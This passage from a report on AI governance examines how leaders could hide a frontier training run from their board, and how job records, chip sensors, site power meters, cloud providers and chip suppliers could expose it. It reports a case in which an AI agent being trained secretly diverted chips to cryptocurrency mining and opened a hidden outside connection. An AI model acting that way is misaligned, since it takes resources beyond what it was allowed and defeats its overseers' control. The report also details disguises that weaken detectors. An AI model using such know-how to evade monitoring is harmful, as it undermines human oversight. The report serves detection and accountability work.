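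Pauses offer another chance to find a hidden job. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs that ran frontier models with code or internet tools, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training had sent questions to an outside chatbot. A secret run on the same machines would have had to stop too, or continue while the other jobs were paused, when it would have been unusually easy to spot.

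OpenAI has also begun to ask for more safety records, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives some directors a source of information about training other than the budget. They would learn most if someone regularly compared the safety documents with the scheduler's list of large jobs. If managers choose which runs to tell the committee about, it is little better protected against concealment than before.

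### Closed records and reserved clusters

The main weakness in all these records is that leaders decide who may read them. They can classify a project as sensitive, limit its entries to a few administrators and give a security reason that would be sound for an ordinary unreleased model. Changing the records is harder than restricting access to them, because the scheduler, the storage system and the repair desk each keep their own, and a false entry in one may not match the others. Forethought recommends that AI companies make their information security "robust against senior executives". For job records, that would mean keeping a copy that no executive could alter or delete, and giving access to someone outside the chief executive's control.

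Leaders could also reserve a whole cluster for the project, which would keep the job out of the common queue, where colleagues could see it. But the chips would still be missing from the common pool. Anyone with both the list of machines the company pays for and the list of machines available to its teams could compare them and find the gap. Most researchers have only the second list. Compute planners and senior infrastructure engineers probably have both, and if the company rents the machines, the cloud provider also has records.

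Growth makes the gap harder to see, because leaders can reserve new chips on arrival instead of taking chips from teams that would complain about losing them. Suppose OpenAI's fleet, 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, tripled in 2026 along with its planned spending on compute. It would gain an average of 290,000 a month. A 10<sup>27</sup> run would then need one month's deliveries, and a 10<sup>26</sup> run would need three days' worth. New data centres often open late, so researchers would find a month's delay easy to believe. But the planners and site engineers would know when the machines had started work.

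## Telling training apart from inference, evaluation and synthetic data generation

Someone who knows that a block of chips is busy may not know what the chips are doing. Leaders could describe a secret training run as serving customers, evaluating models or generating synthetic data. All three are inference, and an AI company does a lot of each. A sceptic could check the description by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, because ordinary training produces a recognisable pattern. This check is much weaker for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

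### What the chips do differently

Inference consists only of forward passes, in which the chips run text through the model's layers to predict the next token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how each parameter contributed to the prediction error, and an optimizer update, in which they adjust the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used these two added phases to distinguish training from inference. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations in the training formula given earlier, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

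Because the chips in a large run all pause together to exchange results, the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published measurements in which computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power drops by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. On a single chip, which has no others to exchange results with, they found a ripple of only a few watts in a draw of about 370 watts. The dips at each checkpoint are deeper but less frequent, and steady inference has no equivalent, as the recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) show.

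Inference has two phases. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of intense arithmetic, and then generate the reply one token at a time, which leaves them waiting for data from memory. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so thousands of replies of different lengths overlap and the load has no single rhythm. Over longer periods, the load follows customer demand. Mughees and colleagues describe daily and weekly cycles with surges around events, whereas training chips stay near full power for days or months.

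Memory use and network traffic also help distinguish training from inference. A training program stores the model, the corrections to it and running averages of those corrections, and its memory use typically climbs to a plateau early on. In inference, the memory used for each reply grows as the reply gets longer. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the memory for a single long answer grew from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. Training also needs far faster connections between chips, at least with the algorithms of 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference as a control, by giving a group of, say, 128 chips high-bandwidth connections to one another but only low-bandwidth connections to the rest of the data centre. The group could then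 answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run.

### Reading the chips' own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study is the broadest test of such clues. It used nine signals that Nvidia chips already report: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flow in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Software read each signal once a second, which doesn't slow the job or reveal anything about the model or its data.

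The dataset contained 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. A classifier made of 400 decision trees labelled each 30-second stretch and was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of training and misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training.

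The researchers then ran five rounds in which they disguised training as something else and retrained the classifier to catch it. The hardest disguises to catch were designed by studying the inner workings of an earlier classifier. The improved classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of these when they were new to it, and all of them once they were included in its training examples. Jobs spread over several chips were easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or better, because of the traffic between chips.

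These are good results, but a 3 per cent error rate matters in a large company. Suppose the equivalent of 870,000 H100s, half of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, were running inference. At that rate about 27,000 of them would be mistaken for training at any moment, nearly as many as the 29,000 that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use for 100 days. An analyst would have to look for chips that are repeatedly flagged together. That should be possible, since a real run keeps the same chips busy for months and errors probably don't keep affecting the same ones. But Rahman and Tajdari didn't test it, and their largest machines were single servers with eight chips.

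They also assume that the readings are genuine. Software on the company's own machines collects the readings, and an administrator with enough control could make it report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a dependable system would need tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to carry them and protection for the monitoring software. Even without these protections, leaders would need help from at least one infrastructure engineer to falsify the readings.

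### Measuring the current from outside

An instrument that the company doesn't control avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. This detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. Disguised training also ran 28 to 69 per cent more slowly.

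Kimpson (November 2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a monitor only to the operator's declared work (inference and idling) and had it flag everything else, so it needed no examples of hidden training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

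The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. When a declared activity was missing from it, the monitor sometimes raised the alarm almost continuously, which at least alerted the verifier to a problem. With other gaps in the reference, it stayed silent and missed every episode of training. It could also stay silent if the reference itself included training. Kimpson concludes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one" and recommends testing it regularly with known training, though that test would also miss some faults. In a company, someone other than the managers under scrutiny would have to supervise the recording. It would also be a much larger job than in the experiment, which used one small model, because a company serves many models under changing loads and the reference must cover each kind of work.

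An alarm from this monitor means that the chips are doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor also flagged non-AI work, and even runs in which the chips performed every step of training but discarded every update, so that the model learned nothing. Measuring the current can show what the chips are doing, but not whether the run produced a better model.

### One meter for a whole site

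Probes on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether a single power meter at the edge of a data centre could detect the once-a-second rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or congested cable slows every chip that has to wait for it. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of training with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The researchers then borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of training that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

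Only one of the eight kinds of disguise they tried seriously weakened this method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. But a frontier run lasts months, and the evidence accumulates. After a day, the method had caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Watching for longer wouldn't catch most of the remaining runs, because their recordings looked too much like ordinary inference for evidence to build up.

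In experiments with a language model of only 30 million parameters, the most effective form of disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality, and the second most effective needed 267 per cent more. If the 93 per cent figure held at the frontier, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 133 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, or 56,000 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. The cost would rise from $190 million to about $370 million. Disguising the run's electricity use would thus make the run more conspicuous to the compute planners and the finance department. But nobody has measured how much extra computation the disguise would need on a large model.

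The detection rates come entirely from simulation. Published measurements support the training half of the simulation, but the inference half was built for the paper and has not been compared with real recordings. The simulation also assumes that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter leaves the signal intact.

A more basic limitation is that they compare a site whose main job is training with one whose main job is inference. That comparison suits a treaty that restricts a site to inference. But an AI company trains models openly, often several at once, so a training rhythm in its research building would be expected. Detecting one is informative only when it contradicts the company's own description, for example if the rhythm appears in a hall that is supposed to be serving customers.

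The meter is also poor at measuring how much computation took place. In a second paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

The meter gives only the total energy used. Energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the state of the chip, so the same reading could come from different amounts of computation. The measure β is the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot rule out, divided by everything the machine could have computed in the declared number format. On Nvidia's A100, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the hidden work could exceed the machine's whole declared capacity. This is possible because hidden work might use a faster number format. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose several other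 restrictions, β fell to 0.059.

Even that would be too loose for a very large company. A fleet of 1.74 million H100s has a theoretical capacity of about 5.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year, and 5.9 per cent of that is about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or three runs of the larger size. The electricity bill can show that the chips were working, but someone still has to account for how their hours were used.

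### When training is mostly inference

All these methods look for the backward pass, the optimizer update or the rhythm they create. Reinforcement learning also has backward passes and optimizer updates, but the model spends most of the time producing the attempts it will learn from. After each update, the new weights go back to the chips that generate attempts, and the loop starts again. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers generate the attempts with the same software they use to answer customers.

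Several groups have timed the loop because they wanted to make it faster. Qin and colleagues measured workloads at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the training of two Cantonese reasoning models, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a method for speeding up generation.

| Measured by | Model or task | Share of time spent generating attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 87% |
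| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30-billion-parameter model | 87% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8-billion-parameter model | 81% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | 64% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers | 49% |

The share of time spent on generation depends mainly on answer length. In a short first stage of the Cantonese project, updates took 41 per cent of the larger model's time and generation only 23 per cent. *CantoneseLLM v2* and *SortedRL* (2026) both find that generation comes to dominate as answers lengthen, and reasoning models produce long answers. The runs most relevant to a frontier model are therefore likely to look the most like inference.

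Nobody has shown how well the detectors would work on reinforcement learning, which is missing from both Rahman and Tajdari's categories of ordinary training and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The site meter is meant to detect a cycle that repeats every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but one round of the Cantonese project's main stage took about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. The faster cycle might appear during the updates, but these took only 10 to 31 per cent of the time in Qin and colleagues' measurements.

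The two jobs can also run on separate chips, and power use can then mislead an observer about which chips are training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that when Olmo 3, a family of language models, was trained this way, the chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each. Those updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent much of their time waiting for attempts. An observer who expected training to use the most power would have suspected the generating chips, which were only running inference. Default settings can make the two jobs even harder to tell apart. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that chips ordinarily stay near their top clock speed in every phase, even while waiting.

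Reinforcement learning produces a recognisable pattern of chip activity over minutes. In one round timed in *EfficientRollout*, 99 per cent of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about two minutes. Most of the chips did little until it finished and the next round began. Customer traffic has no such rounds, and it falls at night. Repeated rounds with no drop at night would therefore be good evidence that a cluster was not serving customers, but weaker evidence of reinforcement learning, because evaluations and synthetic data generation also process large batches at any time of day. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation can even produce a training-like rhythm and set off their detector.

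Synthetic data generation is physically the same as inference, because the chips run forward passes and no weights change. Whether the work contributes to a new model depends on how someone uses the text afterwards, perhaps months later and in another building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges the same difficulty, saying it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than what an existing one is being used for.

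Sometimes the same work is both inference and part of training. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, improves its code-suggestion model by releasing a new version to users and learning from how they respond. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has a similar process for its coding agent. The chips answering those users are also generating the attempts the model learns from, so the company could accurately label their work as either inference or training.

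### Following the weights and the outputs

When the chips' behaviour can't settle the question, an investigator has to look at what goes into and comes out of a job.

| Activity | Do the weights change? | Who or what receives the outputs? | What remains in storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | No | Customers | Conversation logs and usage records |
| Evaluation | No | A test suite or human graders | Scores and sample answers |
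| Synthetic data generation | No | A dataset | Large files that a later training job reads |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, after each round | Scoring software, then the training program | Scored attempts and a series of checkpoints |
| Pre-training | Yes, throughout | Nobody, apart from occasional tests | A series of checkpoints |

The first column is the easiest to check. An engineer can compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights at two different times, and if the fingerprints match, the job didn't train that copy between them. In reinforcement learning, new weights reach the chips generating outputs after every update, whereas a service for customers changes models far less often. Frequent weight transfers to a cluster that is supposedly running tests would therefore need an explanation. Unchanged weights don't rule out a role in training, though, because the job's outputs may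 be used to train a different model.

It therefore matters where the outputs go. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster listed as serving customers produces ten billion tokens a day, but usage records show that customers received six billion. Staff or a test suite may have used the rest, but somebody should be able to say where they went. The form of the outputs can also help. Gholipour and colleagues explain that outputs generated for reinforcement learning normally include a probability for each token, because the training program needs it to update the model. Few customers would ask for these probabilities, so stored outputs with probabilities and scores attached were probably meant for training.

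Checkpoints are even stronger evidence. A trillion-parameter model stored only for running takes up about 2 terabytes in a common 16-bit format, while a training checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes. A job labeled as running a finished model would have little reason to save 14-terabyte files at regular intervals. Evaluation staff also handle checkpoints, but those come from a training run that should have its own entry in the scheduler's log.

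*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates three tasks: counting the computation, classifying the type of work, and checking the details of the model and its data. The sensor studies address the second. Generating synthetic data for a secret model could pass the first two checks, because the computing hours would all be accounted for and the work would be inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that reviewers also log and inspect training data on monitored clusters. Reviewers might then notice a dataset with no known origin, but only if the training job that used it ran on a monitored cluster.

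### Outside verifiers and people inside the company

The sensor studies are meant for an observer who doesn't trust the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this observer the "verifier" and calls the party trying to show that it has kept to the rules the "prover". The prover may be a government that controls every engineer and every machine on the site, which is why clamps and meters that work without the operator's cooperation are of interest.

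A colleague or internal auditor usually has better evidence than power measurements. They may be able to read the job's label, the script that launched it and the program itself. Any machine-learning engineer would need only minutes to identify code that calculates gradients and updates weights. Scher and Thiergart think classification from power alone is likely to be difficult against a state, but they expect classification to become more feasible with even temporary access to the code.

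But the colleague sees only what the permissions allow, and some of it may be false. A label is whatever the person submitting the job typed, and the program in the shared code library may differ from the one that ran. Telemetry is most useful to an insider as a check on such descriptions. If the label says "customer inference" but the hall's power rises and falls once a second, one of them is probably wrong, and the auditor can ask about the mismatch. If the label says "reinforcement learning experiment" and the chips behave accordingly, the auditor has learned nothing about what the model is for or who asked for it. Physical signals can therefore help expose a run that leaders have passed off as something other than training, but they are little use when leaders admit that it is training and lie about its purpose.

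Rerunning part of a job, as in compute accounting, tests the job's description more directly. Baker and colleagues treat this as one half of verification, since it confirms that the company generated a model or an output the way it said. The other half is checking that no large use of chips has gone undeclared. Their sensor methods can't detect small jobs, which fall within the margin of error, so a hidden adjustment to an existing model would probably go undetected by both the meter and the clamp.

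Reruns cover only declared jobs, so an auditor who samples from the company's list will never pick a job that leaders left off it. Choosing racks at random and asking what each one is running would avoid that problem, provided the auditor has a complete list of the racks.

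## What cloud providers and chip suppliers can see

A cloud provider has a complete list of the racks it rents to an AI company, and the company's leaders cannot edit that list. The provider also knows how long the customer has had each machine and, in many cases, how heavily the customer has used it. These records can help expose a secret training project only if they reach someone who doesn't already know about it.

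### Three ways of getting chips

AI companies can rent chips in a cloud shared with other customers, take over a whole site that a provider runs for them, or buy chips and run them themselves. Many combine these arrangements. A company that runs its own chips has no cloud provider watching them, but the chip maker, the landlord and the electricity supplier still have some of the information a cloud provider would have. Contracts differ, so the table shows only what each outside party would usually see.

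| | Shared cloud | Dedicated site run by a provider | Company-owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chip-hours used by each account | Often a fixed charge for the site | The chip maker's invoices, the landlord's rent |
| Capacity | Number and type of chips reserved, and for how long | The whole site, but not how the customer divides it | Number of chips delivered, and where |
| Power | Each cluster, often each machine | The whole site, often each machine | The electricity supplier sees the site's total |
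| Network traffic | Between machines, and in and out of the cluster | The same, where the provider runs the network | Internet carriers see the volume leaving the site |
| Hardware faults | All of them | All of them | Chips returned for repair, requests for support |
| Code and data | Normally no | Normally no | No |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what cloud providers record, based on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones. Providers kept billing records and measured power use and traffic between machines. Some also recorded how busy each chip and its memory were. Providers normally could not keep or inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

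A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation from the number of chips and the hours of use. A customer who reserves tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably wants to train a large model. The provider could check this against the physical signals described in the previous section.

Signs of a large training run wouldn't surprise a provider whose customer is a frontier AI company, since training large models is that customer's business. To recognise a secret run, the provider's staff would have to know that the company's leaders hadn't told the board about it. Directors know what the leaders told them but don't have the provider's records, so someone would have to compare the two.

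Comparing the provider's records with what the leaders told the board would be most useful at a dedicated site. If the customer pays a fixed charge, the bill is the same whether the chips are idle or training a model, so an accountant couldn't detect a run from it. But the provider's power readings and repair tickets would show when the machines started work, and a director could check that date against the leaders' account.

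When the company owns its chips, it holds nearly all the records of their use. Outsiders can still help establish which sites exist. Baker and colleagues treat finding sites as a separate problem from accounting for the use of known data centres, and it needs different evidence, such as delivery records and electricity supply. To check use at a known site, they suggest devices that would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Such devices might be fitted to existing hardware, but many of the tools in their plan did not exist in 2025.

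### What a provider may inspect

The largest AI companies negotiate their own cloud contracts and keep most of the terms confidential, but standard terms show where those negotiations begin. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement in June 2026. In it, AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content, including software and data, except as necessary to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

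An AWS engineer may therefore investigate a machine that keeps failing, but may not read a customer's files to find out what model the customer is training. The promise still allows AWS to measure how much computing the customer uses, which it must do to bill them.

AWS may also suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS to liability, or could be fraudulent. A large training run that is paid for on time would not normally meet any of these conditions. A run hidden from the customer's own board is arguably fraudulent, but AWS would have to know it was hidden before suspending the customer on that ground.

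AWS promises to tell customers if a government demands their content, unless the law forbids it. Leaders who control the company's dealings with AWS could therefore learn of an official inquiry into their project before the directors did.

### Who at the customer hears from the provider

Under the AWS agreement, a person who signs up on a company's behalf declares that they have the authority to bind it. The account needs a valid email address and payment method. The company is responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not it authorised the activity. The suspension clause requires AWS to notify "you", meaning the customer, but doesn't specify anyone within the company.

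Similarly, a 2020 version of the Google Cloud terms, since replaced, let Google announce an unfavourable change to its service commitments by emailing an address the customer had chosen, or by posting a notice in the administrators' console or on a web page. A company's directors are unlikely to read any of these notices.

So if the account holder is in on the secret, these arrangements would not normally alert the board to the run. The provider can meet its obligations by writing to the account holder, who can ignore the message or reply with a cover story. Invoices are the main exception, since someone in finance has to pay them.

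A board could change this with little effort by requiring large computing contracts to name a second recipient, such as the chair of the audit committee, for regular statements of the sites, chips and hours supplied. The provider already has these figures. But executives negotiate the contracts, so a director would need to confirm with the provider that the clause was included and covered every account the company held.

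A case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba shows how a provider's alert can work when the people who receive it want to know the truth. Alibaba researchers described the case in a December 2025 paper on ROME, an AI agent they were training by reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside, reported a burst of security violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

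The research team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training logs, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The model had diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do, and had opened a hidden connection from a server to an outside address.

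The firewall exposed an unauthorised use of training chips that the people running the training had missed. But it reacted to suspicious outbound traffic, and an ordinary training run produces little of that. Heim and colleagues list limited communication with the internet as a sign of large-scale training. The alerts also went to the team in charge of the servers, which was appropriate when the model was at fault, but in a secret project that team would be involved.

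### Proposals for records and checks

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers protect the models on their machines, keep records of who used large amounts of computing, verify what those customers said about their use, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Executive Order 14110 was still in force at the time, and the American government had no good way to check what AI developers reported under it.

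To verify a customer's statements, the provider would first list which of its hardware could train a frontier model efficiently. It would check the identity of anyone who asked for that hardware and require them to declare how they would use it. Software would then compare the declaration with measurements of the job, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. To protect confidentiality, the provider could keep the details to itself and alert the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

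Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", would do little to expose a secret training run if the company rented the chips in its own name, because its leaders would have no need to lie about who they were. If another company rented the chips for them, the provider might find the connection by asking who ultimately owned and controlled that company. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing such checks from banking.

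The declaration is more promising because it would require a particular person to state in writing what the chips were for, and the provider would keep a copy. Even if that person truthfully wrote that the company was training a model, an investigator could later compare the declaration with what the same executives had told the board. Leaders might be less willing to mislead their directors if an outside company held a signed statement that contradicted them.

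Providers might one day be able to check more than the type of work. Many modern chips have a protected area in which a customer can run a program and prove chosen facts about it without revealing the rest. A company could, for example, prove that it had trained a model on a certain dataset. Heim and colleagues intended such proofs for regulators and providers, but a board's technical adviser could receive them too. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

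A provider's records would also be incomplete if a customer divided its work among several accounts or companies. Banks have long dealt with customers who split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect similar splitting of computing work.

In their method, the provider first checks each job a customer runs for its total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels the job as training if all three exceed set limits, as possible training if only some do, and as not training if none do. The limit for total computation has to be far below the legal threshold, because the aim is to find parts of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>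 FLOP, which would cost about $1.9 million at the rental price used earlier.

The provider then adds up the customer's possible training jobs over every period of time. It adds jobs that follow one another, since a later job might continue training the same model, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the combined total passes the legal threshold or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three years. Anyone who stayed below that speed would finish after rivals had moved well ahead. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 2,600 H100s three years.

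Seferis and Fist sensibly point out that disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. They also note that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, because the parts would exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. The experiments they discuss had made some progress towards this, but with models and clusters far smaller than those at the frontier.

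The method has two larger weaknesses when leaders are hiding a run from their own organisation. It depends on providers reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body, which Seferis and Fist say is "currently only partially implemented". It would also constantly flag a frontier AI company for inspection, because the company's known training runs already exceed the legal threshold. An inspector would still need the company's list of approved runs to identify one that wasn't on it.

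A company that rents from four providers may have nobody outside top management who sees all four contracts. A shared report of all the computing the company had rented would give its directors a figure to compare with the budget they approved.

### What the law requires

Executive Order 14110 adopted a small part of this programme. It required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if its machines had fast enough connections. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100s at their advertised speed, so a separate cluster of 29,000 would have been exempt. Cloud providers were also to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but they did not have to check what domestic developers reported about their own runs. The reporting requirements ended with the order in January 2025.

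In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough computing to train a very large model, and to ask about the customer's business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The American rules that have since taken effect for providers are mainly about China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Sellers must describe how the buyer will keep forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely, and must list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

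A more important rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning the controls on remote access with those on shipping the chips.

The rule covers data centres that supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a country, if it knows they will go to such a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that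 combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. About 760 H100s would reach it. Linked data centres are counted together, so dividing a customer's work among them doesn't avoid the threshold.

The rule described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including those customers' indirect owners. A data centre that later starts serving a covered customer may need a licence then. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, so a provider relying on this exemption would have to find out what the customer was using the chips for.

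But an American company training a model in an American data centre for its own leaders is outside these remote-access controls. Providers don't have to check whether the customer's board approved the run, or tell the board about it. The rule's most useful provision for detecting a secret project is a minor one about chip exports. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence, and companies with American headquarters are exempt only if the sender files reports. An American AI company that quietly built a cluster in Malaysia would therefore leave a record with the US government that the chips were delivered, but not of what it did with them.

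### What suppliers have revealed

The best-known disclosures by suppliers were made for reasons unrelated to oversight. In 2026, as SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic was paying it about $1.25 billion a month for computing. Anthropic's own stock-market filing was not yet public, so outsiders learned of one of Anthropic's largest expenses from its supplier.

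SpaceX disclosed the contract because the income mattered to people buying SpaceX shares. Anthropic could not have prevented the disclosure by keeping its own accounts private. But Anthropic's directors presumably knew about a commitment of that size, so the case concerns commercial confidentiality, not deceiving a board.

At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost less than Anthropic paid SpaceX in five days. A secret run of that size on chips Anthropic was already renting would not have changed the published figure.

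Disclosure also depends on the size of the supplier. American accounting rules require a public company to report when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, although it need not name the customer. A $190 million contract would reach that level only at a supplier with annual revenue of $1.9 billion or less. Amazon and Microsoft earn far more than that, so the rule would not require them to report it. A contract with a small provider would be more likely to appear in the provider's accounts.

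Chip makers also learn things that a customer's shareholders may not know. In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, a public company, and the private companies X and xAI. According to an Nvidia memo from December 2023, Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, and Tesla would get chips from later X orders in exchange. CNBC calculated that this delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's chips by months. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

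Other emails show Nvidia staff comparing Musk's public statements with their own order book. One employee noted that a remark to Tesla's investors about its chips "conflicts with bookings". Such a comparison could expose a secret project, and the staff made it in the ordinary course of their work. Unlike most observers, they could check what Musk told investors against the orders of several companies he led.

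The emails don't show whether Tesla's directors knew of the exchange. Nvidia did not announce the mismatch, and the public learned of it only because someone gave the emails to a reporter, about six months after the December memo. A 100-day run could have finished well before then. Nvidia's staff discussed where the 12,000 H100s were going even though they were only about two fifths of what the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would need. But these chips were scarce in late 2023, and a similar change might attract less attention at a company that receives hundreds of thousands a month.

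### The provider's own interests

A provider that suspected a hidden run would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would bring it about $1.9 billion. If it bypassed the chief executive to report its suspicion and was wrong, it could lose the customer, and other customers would wonder what it might say about them. Confidentiality clauses also give it a defensible reason to say nothing.

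Many providers also own part of the AI developers they serve. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such ties give both sides an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent enough of developers.

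Owning a stake in the AI company could also give a cloud provider more reason to raise concerns about a hidden run. An investor with billions of dollars at stake would want to know if executives were using the company's chips for a private purpose, and it may have a way to raise the matter that an ordinary supplier lacks. Microsoft, for example, had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024. But the people who run the cloud would have to pass their suspicions to the people who manage the investment, and the customer's contract might restrict what they could share.

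Some providers also compete with their customers. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Grok models, and Google and Microsoft build their own models too. Customers insist on keeping providers away from their code and data partly because a competitor would want to know what they are training. This restriction makes the provider less able to notice a secret project. If a competitor did raise an alarm, people would suspect it of trying to damage a rival.

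A cloud provider is least independent when the same corporate group owns both the data centres and the AI laboratory. Google's cloud business and its AI researchers ultimately report to the same chief executive, who could restrict access to both sets of records. Heim and colleagues would apply their proposed rules to such groups too, so that a company could not avoid them by describing its computing as internal. But a regulator would then have to inspect the provider directly, and would need its own access to the provider's machines and records.

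## How the spending passes through budgets and ledgers

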